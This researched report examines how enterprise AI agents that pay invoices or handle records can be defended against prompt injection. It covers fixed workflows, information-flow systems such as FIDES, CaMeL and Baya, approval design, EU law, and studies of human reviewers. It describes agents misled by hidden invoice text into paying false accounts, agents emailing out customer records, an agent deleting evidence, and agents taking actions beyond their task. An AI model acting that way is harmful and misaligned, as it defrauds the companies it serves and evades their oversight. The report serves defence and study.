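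FIDES therefore hides untrusted text from the main model and lets a quarantined model answer narrow questions about it. If the only permitted answers are yes and no, an attacker can influence only one bit, which is too little to hold an instruction. A company might trust a yes or no for some actions but never trust free text. That would suit a question like "Does this invoice mention a change of bank?", where either answer leads to a safe step. A false yes delays a payment, and after a false no the robot still compares the numbers.

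The proof covers only direct flows of data. An observer could still learn something from which tools the agent calls, since the choice of tool may depend on a secret. FIDES also enforces only the policies somebody has written. None of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded with policies on, but 21 did with them off, about as many as with the simple limit on tools.

According to the paper's summary, with GPT-4o FIDES completed 8 per cent more tasks than a basic agent. The basic agent was under the same policies, which stop it from doing much of its work. Averaged over the four settings, it completed about 84 per cent of tasks with no protection and 42 per cent with the policies on, while FIDES completed 50 per cent. A buyer with no protection today would therefore see the share of tasks completed fall by about 34 points. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES's lead over the basic agent grew to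 16 points.

The completion rate for banking tasks fell from 98.8 to 52.5 per cent, but the policy was meant to block many of the tasks that failed. These tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as scheduling a payment, and under the policy an agent that had read the file was no longer trusted. Paying a supplier's invoice also involves reading a file and acting on it. To pay invoices both securely and automatically, a company needs a trusted source for the account number, which the comparing robot has in the supplier's record.

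### False data in an honest plan

Later work concentrates on attackers who supply false facts rather than instructions. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) separates control-flow integrity from data-flow integrity, which requires that untrusted data neither determine which approved branch runs nor supply security-critical values. For example, an agent might classify invoices in a workflow that pays routine ones immediately and sends unusual ones to a manager. An attacker who gets his invoice classified as routine avoids the manager without adding a step to the workflow.

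*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested CaMeL against attacks that used false data. The attacks succeeded 49.1 per cent of the time without a defence and 25.0 per cent with CaMeL's two models but no policies. Adding normal policies reduced the rate only to 23.1 per cent, because the software failed to track which extracted values were untrusted. A stricter version that tracked them properly stopped every attack. The fixed program therefore roughly halved the success rate, but stopping the remaining attacks required correct checks on the values. According to the paper, writing a complete set of policies for a real company is much harder than writing one for a test.

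The weakness in the normal version was a fault in the software, not the idea, but a customer would lose money either way. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), which considers the design for companies, also criticises the design's use of Python, a flexible language in which it is hard to prove where data can go. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a newer system called Agent-Sentry tracks whether untrusted sources have influenced the sensitive values in a tool call, such as the account number for an invoice.

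*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents Baya, which extends the fixed program to agents that use websites. People first build a documented list of everything the agent may do on a site. Where the site has no suitable programming interface, they write a small browser automation to do the clicking, much as an RPA developer would. A model then writes a program from these operations without seeing the live site. If the program fails, the model receives only a restricted error report, so that an attacker can't use error messages to reach the model.

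Baya completed 77.8 per cent of 581 tasks, compared with 66.7 per cent for an ordinary agent that could use the sites' programming interfaces as well as a browser. In a separate security test, no attack succeeded against Baya, while 16.2 per cent succeeded against the ordinary agent. The higher completion rate suggests that better security doesn't always reduce the number of tasks completed, although part of the improvement came from people documenting the sites by hand. Baya took 327 seconds per task on average, nearly four times as long as the ordinary agent. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that systems that track data flow are generally slow. A five-minute delay matters less when processing invoices than when answering a customer in a chat.

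Chow and colleagues exclude attacks that change the outcome of a task without adding an action, such as a seller who tricks the agent into buying a counterfeit. A false account number is the same kind of attack, so even Baya would need the check against the supplier's record.

The results in the table come from different tests and models, so each row supports a comparison only with its own unprotected agent.

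| Design | What outside text cannot do | Successful attacks, without and with the design | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selection | Trigger an action that is not on the list | Not measured | Not measured; anything off the list is impossible |
| Fixed steps, results hidden from the model | Add a step | 152 and 0 | Down from 84% to 46% |
| CaMeL, without policies | Add a step to an agent's program | 12.9% and 0.2% | Down 21.6 points |
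| FIDES, with policies | Trigger a call the policy forbids | 152 and 0 | Down from 84% to 50% |
| Baya | Add an operation to the program | 16.2% and 0% | Up from 66.7% to 77.8%, but nearly four times slower |

None of these experiments tested UiPath. The nearest equivalent in its products is a workflow that calls an agent for one judgment and then runs a robot. A developer writes the plan once for all invoices, and the company can test it before using it. In CaMeL, a model writes a new program for each request, which is more flexible but leaves less time for testing. If an agent directs the job and calls robots as tools, no fixed plan protects the company, so each robot has to check its own inputs.

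### The same split in rival products

UiPath's competitors have also added fixed steps to their agents, but in different places. Salesforce's Agent Script, a language for writing Agentforce agents, combines ordinary-language instructions with conditions, variables and set transitions. A developer can, for example, make the refund action unavailable until another action has confirmed the customer's identity. The model still runs the conversation between these points. The condition is only as reliable as the variable it tests, so the confirmation should come from a lookup and not from the model's assessment that the customer sounds genuine.

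Agent flows in Microsoft's Copilot Studio are closer to UiPath's robots. A flow is a fixed series of actions that an agent can call as a tool or an event can start. If the agent in the ShareLeak test had been given only a flow that sends a standard acknowledgement, the attacker could not have used email to take the customer records. But a flow that accepts any recipient and any text from the agent would have been no safer than the original Outlook action.

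Pega, an older vendor of workflow software, advocates using models mainly at design time. A model helps draft the workflow, people review it, and the finished workflow runs as rules. An invoice that arrives later can't influence the model, because the model is no longer running. This is the strongest separation of the three, but the least adaptable. A process that has to interpret an unfamiliar document still needs a model while it runs, and the company again has to decide what that model's answer may affect.

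### Robots that break, hold passwords and use models

Critics of RPA have long complained that a redesigned screen can halt a robot. In a post for the launch of its agent platform, UiPath recalls how its first major product worked in 2013. The product recorded a task on screen, then replayed it by searching for the picture of each button, calculating its position and clicking there, so it depended on every button looking the same.

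A robot that runs into a problem with a payment should usually stop, because the money stays where it is and somebody finds out. Clicking the wrong button is more dangerous, but a developer can guard against that by having the robot read back the saved record before it continues. If the accounting system has a programming interface, the robot can use that instead of the screen. Frequent stoppages still take up staff time and tempt companies to let an agent do the step instead.

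A robot also needs credentials to log in to the accounting system and enter payments, and its account can often do far more than one invoice requires. An agent that can call the robot can use those rights, which makes the robot another possible confused deputy. UiPath says that RPA workflows act as "secure, permissioned tools" and keep agents away from the systems they operate. This is correct if the workflow accepts little input from the agent. An agent that can send only an invoice number can reach one payment, but if the robot accepts any database query, the agent can reach the database however well the company guards the robot's password. Separate accounts for reading records, changing bank details and making payments would limit the damage from a badly designed workflow.

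The newest objection is that the robots have started to use AI models themselves. UiPath's Healing Agent, for example, uses AI to handle screen changes, such as a button that has moved. When it repairs a robot during a run, the steps are no longer entirely fixed in advance. The screen may also show text written by an outsider, such as an invoice description, which could give injected instructions a new way to reach the AI.

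The Healing Agent has a much narrower job than an agent that processes invoices, since it only has to find a button and doesn't decide whom to pay. A company can also have it suggest repairs for a developer to review instead of applying them during the run. That would be sensible for any robot that moves money or changes bank details, though the robot would be out of action until the developer had reviewed the repair. Automatic repair carries little risk for a robot that only copies delivery dates. In either case, the comparison with the supplier's record should run as separate code that the Healing Agent can't alter, so that a wrongly repaired robot still can't pay an account the company doesn't have on record.

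## Why is a person asked to approve, and is approval really mandatory?

A robot that compares account numbers will stop the false $18,400 invoice, but only because a developer foresaw that kind of fraud. In Dines's arrangement, a person also has to accept the agent's recommendation before the robot acts. Companies want this approval for several reasons, and an approval that satisfies one can fall short on another. Whether anyone can skip it depends on who requires it, and the law rarely does for an ordinary invoice.

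### Five jobs for one approver

The most obvious reason is to catch errors and manipulation. An accounts manager may know that this supplier has used the same bank for ten years, and she can call to ask about a change. She needs to see the PDF and the supplier's record because a misled agent's summary may be misleading. People miss manipulated requests too, so the robot's check is still needed.

Some cases need human judgment even when the agent has made no mistake. In OpenAI's example of the lapsing subscription, no rule determines whether the company wants the service for another year. The approver needs the authority to commit the company and may need options beyond yes and no, since the best answer might be to renew for a month.

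Approval also makes somebody responsible. After a bad payment, an auditor can ask a named manager what she knew and why she approved it. Holding her responsible is fair only if she had enough time and information to decide. A manager who approves 300 invoices in an afternoon has little time to check each one, so her approval gives the company little more than a record of who approved them.

Finance departments have an older reason for requiring approval, called separation of duties. They divide the work so that no single employee can add a supplier, enter its invoice and release the payment, which means fraud normally takes two people. An agent with tools for all three jobs undoes this, because an attacker has to mislead only that agent. Approval restores the separation only if the approver is not the employee the agent is working for. If a clerk starts an agent that uses her access rights,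 and she also approves its request, one person has both prepared and approved the payment.

The law also requires human involvement in some decisions, but it is much more concerned with hiring and lending than with invoices.

### How an invoice waits for a person in UiPath

In UiPath's *Scaling agentic AI starts with controlled agency*, a marketing post, the company calls human review a "planned interrupt pattern", with people approving outputs at checkpoints chosen in advance. For the invoice, a workflow with such a checkpoint would run like this:

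1. The agent returns its recommendation to the workflow, including the supplier, the amount and the account number.
2. The workflow creates a task for a person and suspends itself. UiPath saves its state and frees the robot for other work, so the wait can last for days.
3. The task appears in Action Center, UiPath's inbox for work that needs a person. The developer has decided whether it goes to a named employee or to a group.
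4. The approver opens a form. The developer has also decided which information it shows, which fields she can edit and which answers she can give.
5. She submits the form, and the workflow resumes with her answer and any values she changed. If she approved, it starts the robot. If she rejected the payment, it ends or follows whatever path the developer built for rejections.

The approval's usefulness depends largely on what the form shows. A form with only the supplier's name, the amount and the agent's summary can hide a false account number, because the name and amount are correct and the attacker may control the agent that wrote the summary. A better form shows the account number from the invoice next to the one on file and includes the PDF. The workflow, not the agent, should fetch the number on file, because a misled agent could supply a false one.

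An approver who can edit the account number can correct a misread digit, but she can also introduce a mistake or commit fraud after the earlier checks have finished. The robot should therefore compare the account number with the supplier's record after the approval, even if the workflow has already done so for the form.

The step that follows approval also matters. In the steps above, the workflow passes the approved values straight to the robot. If an agent directs the job, it may ask for approval, get it and then call the payment tool itself. The model chooses the values for that call with the hidden text still in its context, so it could request approval for one account and pay another. To prevent this, the software has to hold the payment call itself, show the approver its exact values and run it only with the values she accepted.

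### Every invoice, or only the doubtful ones

An approval step built into the workflow runs for every invoice, whether or not anything looks wrong, so an attacker can't avoid it by escaping detection. But approving 2,000 invoices a month at three minutes each takes 100 hours of staff time.

Companies can save most of that time by escalating only some cases to a person. UiPath's guardrails can escalate a case when they trigger, but if the injection detector misses the hidden text, nobody receives the case.

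A fixed rule is more dependable, such as requiring approval whenever the account number differs from the one on file. A rule based on the amount is easier to avoid. If approval starts at $10,000, an attacker can send two invoices for $9,200 each.

The agent can also ask for help itself. This suits unclear cases such as the subscription, where the model may detect that it lacks an instruction. It is a poor defence against manipulation, because an attacker who plants text to change the account number can also write that a manager has already approved the change. An instruction in the agent's prompt to always ask before paying is weak for the same reason. UiPath contrasts limits enforced by the platform with "prompt-level instructions that models can reason around".

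UiPath also describes feeding people's answers back into an agent through its memory so that it improves. If a company lets an agent reuse an old answer instead of asking again, one mistaken approval could be repeated in many later cases. Reusing answers might be acceptable for matching product names, but a person should review each new bank account.

### What "mandatory" can mean

People call an approval mandatory when the law, company policy or the product's default settings require it, or when the process has no path around it. These cases differ in who can remove the approval.

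| Source of the requirement | Who can remove it | The $18,400 invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Lawmakers | Neither the EU AI Act nor the GDPR requires a person to approve it |
| Company policy | Management | A policy might require a manager's approval above $10,000 |
| Process design | Anyone who can publish a new version of the process | The workflow can't start the robot without the approver's answer |
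| Product default | Anyone who can edit the agent's settings | The payment tool asks first until someone switches that off |

A policy has no effect on an agent unless somebody builds it into the software. An employee who has read the finance manual may stop at its $10,000 payment limit, but an agent with an unrestricted payment tool will not.

In Dines's arrangement, approval is part of the process design. UiPath recommends an approval step, but its post leaves administrators and developers to decide which actions need explicit authorisation, and they can build a process without one. Once the step exists, the agent can't remove it, which is the step's main advantage over an instruction in a prompt. A developer can still remove it, so a company that depends on the step should have a second person review changes to the workflow, for the same reason it has a second person review payments.

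### Thirteen platforms in the AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest picture of what such products offer. The researchers used language models to search for candidates, found 95, and kept 30 that met criteria for autonomy, importance and public availability. Thirteen are enterprise platforms, including Copilot Studio, Agentforce, ServiceNow's AI Agents and HubSpot's Breeze. UiPath's Autopilot was a candidate but is not among the 30, so the findings describe UiPath's market but not Autopilot itself.

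Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents, websites and demonstrations, and another researcher checked each entry. They gave the companies four weeks to send corrections. Only 23 per cent responded, and four companies made substantive comments. The results describe the products as of 31 December 2025. The researchers ran no experiments, so the Index measures what companies disclose and may miss things they do but don't disclose.

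It grades autonomy by the role left to the user, from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user can only watch. At level 4 the user is an approver. On enterprise platforms, the person designing an agent controls it closely, but the finished agent often works at levels 3 to 5. Staufer and colleagues name six platforms on which an event such as a new email can start an agent that then finishes its task without human involvement: Glean, Google Gemini Enterprise, IBM watsonx, Microsoft Copilot Studio, n8n and OpenAI AgentKit.

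Six is probably an undercount, because a separate case study by the same researchers describes HubSpot agents that start automatically and can work in the background without approval, and HubSpot is not among the six. The finding also covers only what the platforms permit, so a customer of any of the six might still require approval for payments. The Index has no data on how many do.

Platforms for building agents mostly leave protection to the customer. Staufer and colleagues found that Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI AgentKit generally offer guardrails as optional modules and publish little about built-in ones. Seven of the 13 enterprise platforms describe guardrails that customers can set up but describe no sandboxing, which is running an agent in an isolated environment to limit the damage it can do. This division of labour is arguably reasonable, since a vendor such as HubSpot can't know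 every use its customers will find for an agent. But customers can't inspect the underlying model, so vendor and customer each have to rely on work by the other that they can't see.

Buyers who want to know whether an approval step survives an attack will usually have to test it themselves, because few test results are published. Of the 30 agents, 25 have no published results from internal safety tests. The researchers found third-party testing for only three, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex, none of which is an enterprise platform. HubSpot had a firm called PacketLabs try to break into its product, but published neither the method nor the results. Across the eight safety fields, information was missing in 66 per cent of cases for enterprise platforms and 44 per cent for chat products.

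### Three vendors' defaults

ServiceNow lets a customer choose whether an agent's tools run in supervised mode, where each action waits for a person's approval, or in autonomous mode, where it doesn't. AppOmni's attack depended on tools running in autonomous mode. The ServiceNow entry in AI Agent Index's *AI Agents* places the finished agent at level 4 and records that it "can seek user approval before continuing". Because approval is optional, that level describes a supervised agent and is too low for an autonomous one. ServiceNow advertises thousands of ready-made agents, so a customer should check each one's mode before switching it on.

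According to the entry, it is unclear which guardrails ServiceNow runs in the background, although MdKamranA's post describes Now Assist Guardian in some detail. The entry's field for ways to stop an agent repeats the text from the monitoring field and mentions no stop control. Gaps like these are a reason to treat the Index as a starting point for questions to a vendor.

In supervised mode, ServiceNow asks the user to approve. That may be enough to stop a mistaken update to a ticket, but it doesn't separate duties if the same user requested the update.

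HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, sorts agents' tools into those that get data, generate content or take action. By default, a person has to review an action before it runs, and the agent inbox lists the waiting run as "Needs approval". HubSpot's *Use tools in Breeze studio*, updated in July 2026, explains how to turn this review off with a switch called "Review before running this tool".

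How much this default covers depends partly on the tool's developer. According to HubSpot's developer documentation, the developer assigns the tool's category, and the default review applies to tools that take action. But every custom tool, even one that only gets data, sends the agent's inputs to a web address the developer chose. Injected text can't change that address, but customer records could still reach an outside company without anyone reviewing the call.

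HubSpot's own pages also leave some doubt about whether review is on by default for built-in tools. *Use assistants and agents in Breeze studio*, from April 2026, tells customers to switch it on for the tool that writes to CRM records, which suggests that it may start switched off. Once it is on, CRM updates in automated workflows need approval too. HubSpot allows up to 1,000 automated runs a day. At one minute per approval, reviewing that many would take almost 17 hours, so a busy customer has a strong incentive to switch the review off again.

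Developers can also have a HubSpot tool pause the agent while it waits for something elsewhere, such as a decision in the company's own approval software. By default, the pause expires after a week, and the agent can then continue. If the approver is on a two-week holiday, the agent could proceed without her approval. Any approval step needs a rule for what happens when nobody answers, and for payments the default should be not to send the money.

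Salesforce reportedly changed its default because of PipeLeak, in which an agent emailed customer records to Capsule's researchers. According to Claw Times, a Salesforce spokesperson said agents' email actions now require human confirmation by default. If so, an agent attacked as in PipeLeak would by default need a person's approval before sending the email. Capsule's main objection would remain. According to a CSO Online article reposted on longform.social, the firm sees insecure defaults as the deeper issue and argues that untrusted text should not be able to redefine an agent's goals. Without confirmation in Salesforce's own documentation, the evidence for the new default is weak, since it is a second-hand account of a spokesperson's statement. It is also unclear whether the change reached agents that customers had already built.

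*Salesforce Agentforce Agent Security Risks*, by the security vendor Adversa AI, reports, however, that custom actions can send email without confirmation unless the customer turns confirmation on for each one. Both accounts could be right if the new default covers only Salesforce's ready-made email actions, or Adversa AI may be describing the older behaviour. Until Salesforce clarifies this, customers should assume that confirmation is off and check by having each agent try to email a test address.

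### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Under Article 26, the company using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

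None of this generally requires a person to approve each action. Oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so it may sometimes be enough for a person to monitor the system and intervene. Article 14 comes closest to requiring approval when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

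The high-risk business uses include recruiting, promoting and dismissing staff, assessing a person's creditworthiness, and pricing life and health insurance. An agent that ranks job applicants, like the one in David C's doctored-CV example, would therefore normally need Article 14 oversight. A company that builds such an agent on a general-purpose platform may take on the legal duties of its maker, because it has given the software a high-risk purpose. It would then need a reliable way to stop the agent. Staufer and colleagues found no documented stop control for HubSpot's Breeze, IBM watsonx or n8n.

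These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed above, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and toys.

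Paying a supplier's invoice is not on the high-risk list, so Article 14 will not require anyone to approve it even after those dates. If the agent also assessed whether a self-employed customer was creditworthy enough to pay later, that part of its work would probably be high-risk.

### What Article 22 of the GDPR requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention.

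Article 22 has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, that the law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. A company relying on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. This can happen after the decision, so even where Article 22 applies, it doesn't always require approval beforehand.

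Unlike the AI Act, Article 22 does not distinguish between an agent and a robot. If a robot with fixed rules refuses every loan applicant below a certain income, its refusals are automated decisions, just as a language model's would be. Moving execution from an agent to a robot therefore does nothing to satisfy Article 22.

Adding an approver may not satisfy the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions. European data protection authorities expect the approver to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and they do not count a token gesture as human involvement. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU held that a credit agency's automated calculation of a person's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender who receives the score "draws strongly" on it. An employer whose staff accept nearly every ranking an agent gives them could face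 a similar argument.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions about people, so it does not apply to paying the $18,400 invoice, which comes from a company. A freelancer's invoice does contain personal data, but paying her the agreed sum would rarely harm her. Automatically refusing to pay might harm her if she depended on the money. A company would therefore have a person review refusals if it were worried about Article 22, and payments if it were worried about fraud.

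## How well do people catch a manipulated request?

A company that has a person approve payments relies on that person to notice the false ones. In experiments published in 2026, people reviewing the work of AI agents missed between about a quarter and nine-tenths of the problems researchers had planted. They did best when the screen gave them the relevant facts and many of the requests were bad, and worst when they were busy with a task and had no particular reason to expect trouble.

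### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is over-reliance on automated output, which overseers should watch for under the EU AI Act. A manager affected by it reads "matches purchase order, recommend payment" and approves without opening the purchase order. Approval fatigue is the habit of accepting requests because nearly all of them are harmless. A manager with this habit may not trust the agent at all, but she has clicked "approve" 200 times this week and nothing has gone wrong. A better screen may help someone who trusts the summary too much, but not someone who has stopped reading the screen.

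Both problems are older than language models. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traces the first to research on industrial automation. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out the irony that automating routine work turns people into supervisors but takes away the practice they need to step in when the automation fails. Later studies found that the more reliable a system is, the less closely people monitor it.

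*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier computer-security findings that few users paid attention to permission screens when installing an app, and that people accepted consent notices that looked familiar.

### What reviewers missed

In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues had 303 people do ordinary tasks with the help of agents that the researchers had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a CV changed the agent's ranking of the candidates, much as in David C's example. In another, a malicious email made the agent leak information and delete the evidence. Each participant did three of nine tasks and then answered a neutral question about whether anything had seemed unusual.

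Among people who saw only a warning notice at the start, 8.6 per cent answered "yes" or "unsure", compared with 25 per cent of those interrupted by an alert when the agent produced something suspicious. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so it is uncertain how large this improvement was, but the rate was low in every group. Before the test, about three-quarters of the participants felt confident that they could spot problems with AI, but they did no better than the rest.

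These participants were using an agent, not approving its requests. Hossain and colleagues tested approval with 80 unpaid volunteers, who each decided on 12 requests. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Text injected into a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks normal, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains the rows the user wanted to withhold.

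Volunteers who saw only a short description of each action approved 55 per cent of the unsafe requests. The rate would probably be higher in a company, where an accounts manager might see one false invoice in several thousand. Half of the requests in this experiment were unsafe, so the volunteers soon had reason to be suspicious.

People also approve actions that nobody asked the agent to take. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3 per cent of those seven. Nobody had manipulated the agent, and some of the extra actions were arguably helpful, such as telephoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 allowed.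 Without that call, the rate falls to 32 per cent, but 12 people still let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet and 12 let it read private messages.

Errors in finished work are also hard to catch. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 programmers complete tasks with a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the automatic checks. The programmers found and fixed 28 of the 71 faults. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. An employer therefore can't find doubtful approvals by asking approvers how sure they were. Time spent was a better sign. Programmers averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time went on repairs.

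### Approval rates in Claude Code

The best published figures from an agent in everyday use come from Claude Code, which writes and runs software. By default, it used to ask the user before running a command or changing a file. Its maker, Anthropic, acknowledges in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that people stop paying close attention to such requests over time.

Users approve 97 per cent of the commands they are asked to review, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* quotes an earlier Anthropic figure of 93 per cent. Most commands are harmless and should be approved, so neither figure proves carelessness. Judging users by their approval rate would require knowing how many requests should have been refused.

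Approval prompts are only part of the supervision. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, who also set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the result. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents. They may read plans more carefully than commands, or a plan may contain more to disagree with. Either way, users stop some bad ideas before they reach a permission prompt.

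To measure what people miss, Anthropic used 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

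The company published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with that classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also working on a project that wasn't theirs, and may have been less careful than with their own systems, but that alone probably doesn't explain the difference between 13.6 and 89 per cent. Real users also avoid the prompts, starting 25 per cent of interactive sessions in a mode that skips them. Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which are its product's closest equivalent to a large payment.

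### Would an accounts manager do better?

There are good reasons to think an accounts manager is more likely than a programmer to catch a manipulated request. Reviewing payments is part of her job, and requests wait in her inbox until she is ready for them, whereas a programmer gets approval prompts in the middle of other work. She may also have to explain a loss to her employer. She can compare a bank account with the company's records and telephone the supplier, while a programmer often has nothing so simple to check an unfamiliar command against.

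On the other hand, the command in the Claude Code test was meant to look dangerous, while a fraudster designs a false invoice to look routine. These differences would shift the rate in opposite directions, so the 13.6 per cent isn't a reliable estimate for finance or HR. The decline during long sessions is more likely to apply there too, because a long run of harmless requests can dull attention whatever the requests contain.

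It is also unclear how much professional knowledge helps. Among the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' test, the seven who rated themselves advanced caught 57 per cent of the hidden faults and the six beginners caught 17 per cent. But among people who saw only the notice in Li and colleagues' test, 6.8 per cent of technical professionals spotted a compromised agent, compared with 9.6 per cent of other people. An expert may be good at judging the work and still not ask whether someone has tampered with the agent that did it. Li and colleagues leave open whether this applies to experts in finance and HR, and none of these studies observed such staff at work.

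### Seventeen hours or fifty minutes

Suppose a company's agents make 2,000 requests a day and a person spends 30 seconds reviewing each one. The reviews would take almost 17 hours a day, which is more than two full-time jobs. If 5 per cent of the requests change bank details or exceed a limit, reviewing only those 100 would take 50 minutes.

Thirty seconds is realistic for a quick decision. The median in Hossain and colleagues' experiment was between 16 and 39 seconds, depending on the screen. But thirty seconds is rather short for checking a new bank account. If the company had only 100 requests to review, it could spend five minutes on each and still need only half the time it would take to look quickly at all 2,000.

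Reviewing fewer requests saves time, but it improves protection only if approvers use that time to check the remaining requests more carefully. In an invented example, a rule selects 90 per cent of manipulated requests for review and lets the rest through. If an approver who sees every request catches 15 per cent of the manipulated ones, and one who sees only the selected requests catches 60 per cent of those in her queue, the company stops 54 out of 100 manipulated requests instead of 15. But if the approver is no more attentive than before and still catches only 15 per cent, the company stops 13 or 14, slightly fewer than when she saw everything. This second outcome is a real possibility, because nearly all of the selected requests will still be legitimate.

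### What the approver needs to see

Because a misled agent's summary can hide a false account number, the approver also needs information that the agent did not write:

- **The source document.** This should include the text that software extracted from the PDF, with any part that is invisible on the page marked. Otherwise she sees a normal invoice while the agent has read hidden instructions.
- **The exact action.** The screen should show the amount and the full account number that the robot will receive. OpenAI similarly advises showing the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service.
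- **The change from the stored record.** For example: "Account on file ends in 2207, unchanged for ten years. This payment goes to an account ending in 9815."

The last of these probably helps most with a false bank account, since the approver only has to compare two numbers. Li and colleagues found that interrupting alerts worked much better when checking was easy. The share of people who noticed something wrong rose from 9.8 to 50 per cent in a web search task, but only from 7.9 to 15 per cent in a task that required comparing travel options.

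Hossain and colleagues measured the effect of giving people more information. They showed each of four screens to 20 volunteers, who made 240 decisions per screen, half of them on unsafe requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
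| The exact action, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated and linked to the evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Adding facts to the screen produced most of the improvement, but volunteers took longer over each decision and refused a few more legitimate requests. On the last screen, a sentence above the buttons stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, so volunteers didn't have to work this out from the log. Unsafe approvals fell by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this could be chance, as the 95 per cent interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When the problem depended on a chain of several earlier steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two screens.

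That sentence describes what will happen and leaves the approver to judge whether it is allowed. A screen that supplies the verdict can make approvers more confident in wrong answers. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that put a green tick beside each requirement the agent appeared to have met. The ticks followed the agent's own reasoning, so requirements it had wrongly judged as met got one too. Twelve employees of a technology company judged results with this interface and with an ordinary one. They were somewhat faster with the ticks, but their accuracy was 77 per cent, against 73 per cent with the ordinary interface, which is no meaningful difference in so small a test. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the ticks and 3.6 without. A payment screen should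 therefore show "verified" only where ordinary code has done the check, and should show what the code compared.

Attackers can also make approval messages themselves misleading, which is another reason to have ordinary software write them instead of the agent.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

**Independent data** has the best support, though some of it is indirect. The facts on Hossain and colleagues' fuller screens came from software that recorded the agent's actions, not from the agent's own account. The researchers didn't test the same screens with facts from a misled agent, but such an agent could leave out the damaging ones. When they used the recording software to block actions automatically, without a person, the share of tests in which an unsafe action went through fell from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent for one agent. Where a fixed check can settle the question, as with a bank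 account on file, it makes sense to run the check first and ask the person about what remains.

**Review by risk** clearly reduces the workload, but the evidence that it improves judgment is weak. In Yan's experiment, a model screened the 18 actions for one group and sent them ten to review, including all seven excessive ones. This group blocked 53.9 per cent of the excessive actions, while people who reviewed all 18 actions blocked 59.6 per cent. Another group, who wrote their own rules in advance, chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about and blocked only about 40 per cent overall.

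Fewer prompts did not make these people more careful. However, each participant spent only about two minutes on decisions, too little time for much fatigue to develop, so we can infer little from the result about someone facing 2,000 requests a day. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) sensibly recommends deciding explicitly what oversight applies to financial transfers, deletions and permission changes. This avoids the mistake of Yan's rule-writers, who put off most decisions until the agent prompted them.

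The case for **limiting how many requests each person reviews** rests on the drop in refusals from 17 to 5 per cent in the Claude Code test. Anthropic did not test such a limit directly, and people refused few dangerous commands even when fresh, so a limit can't make up for a poor screen. A limit can also be expensive. At 50 requests per person per day, the company in the example would need two approvers for the selected 100 requests, but 40 for all 2,000.

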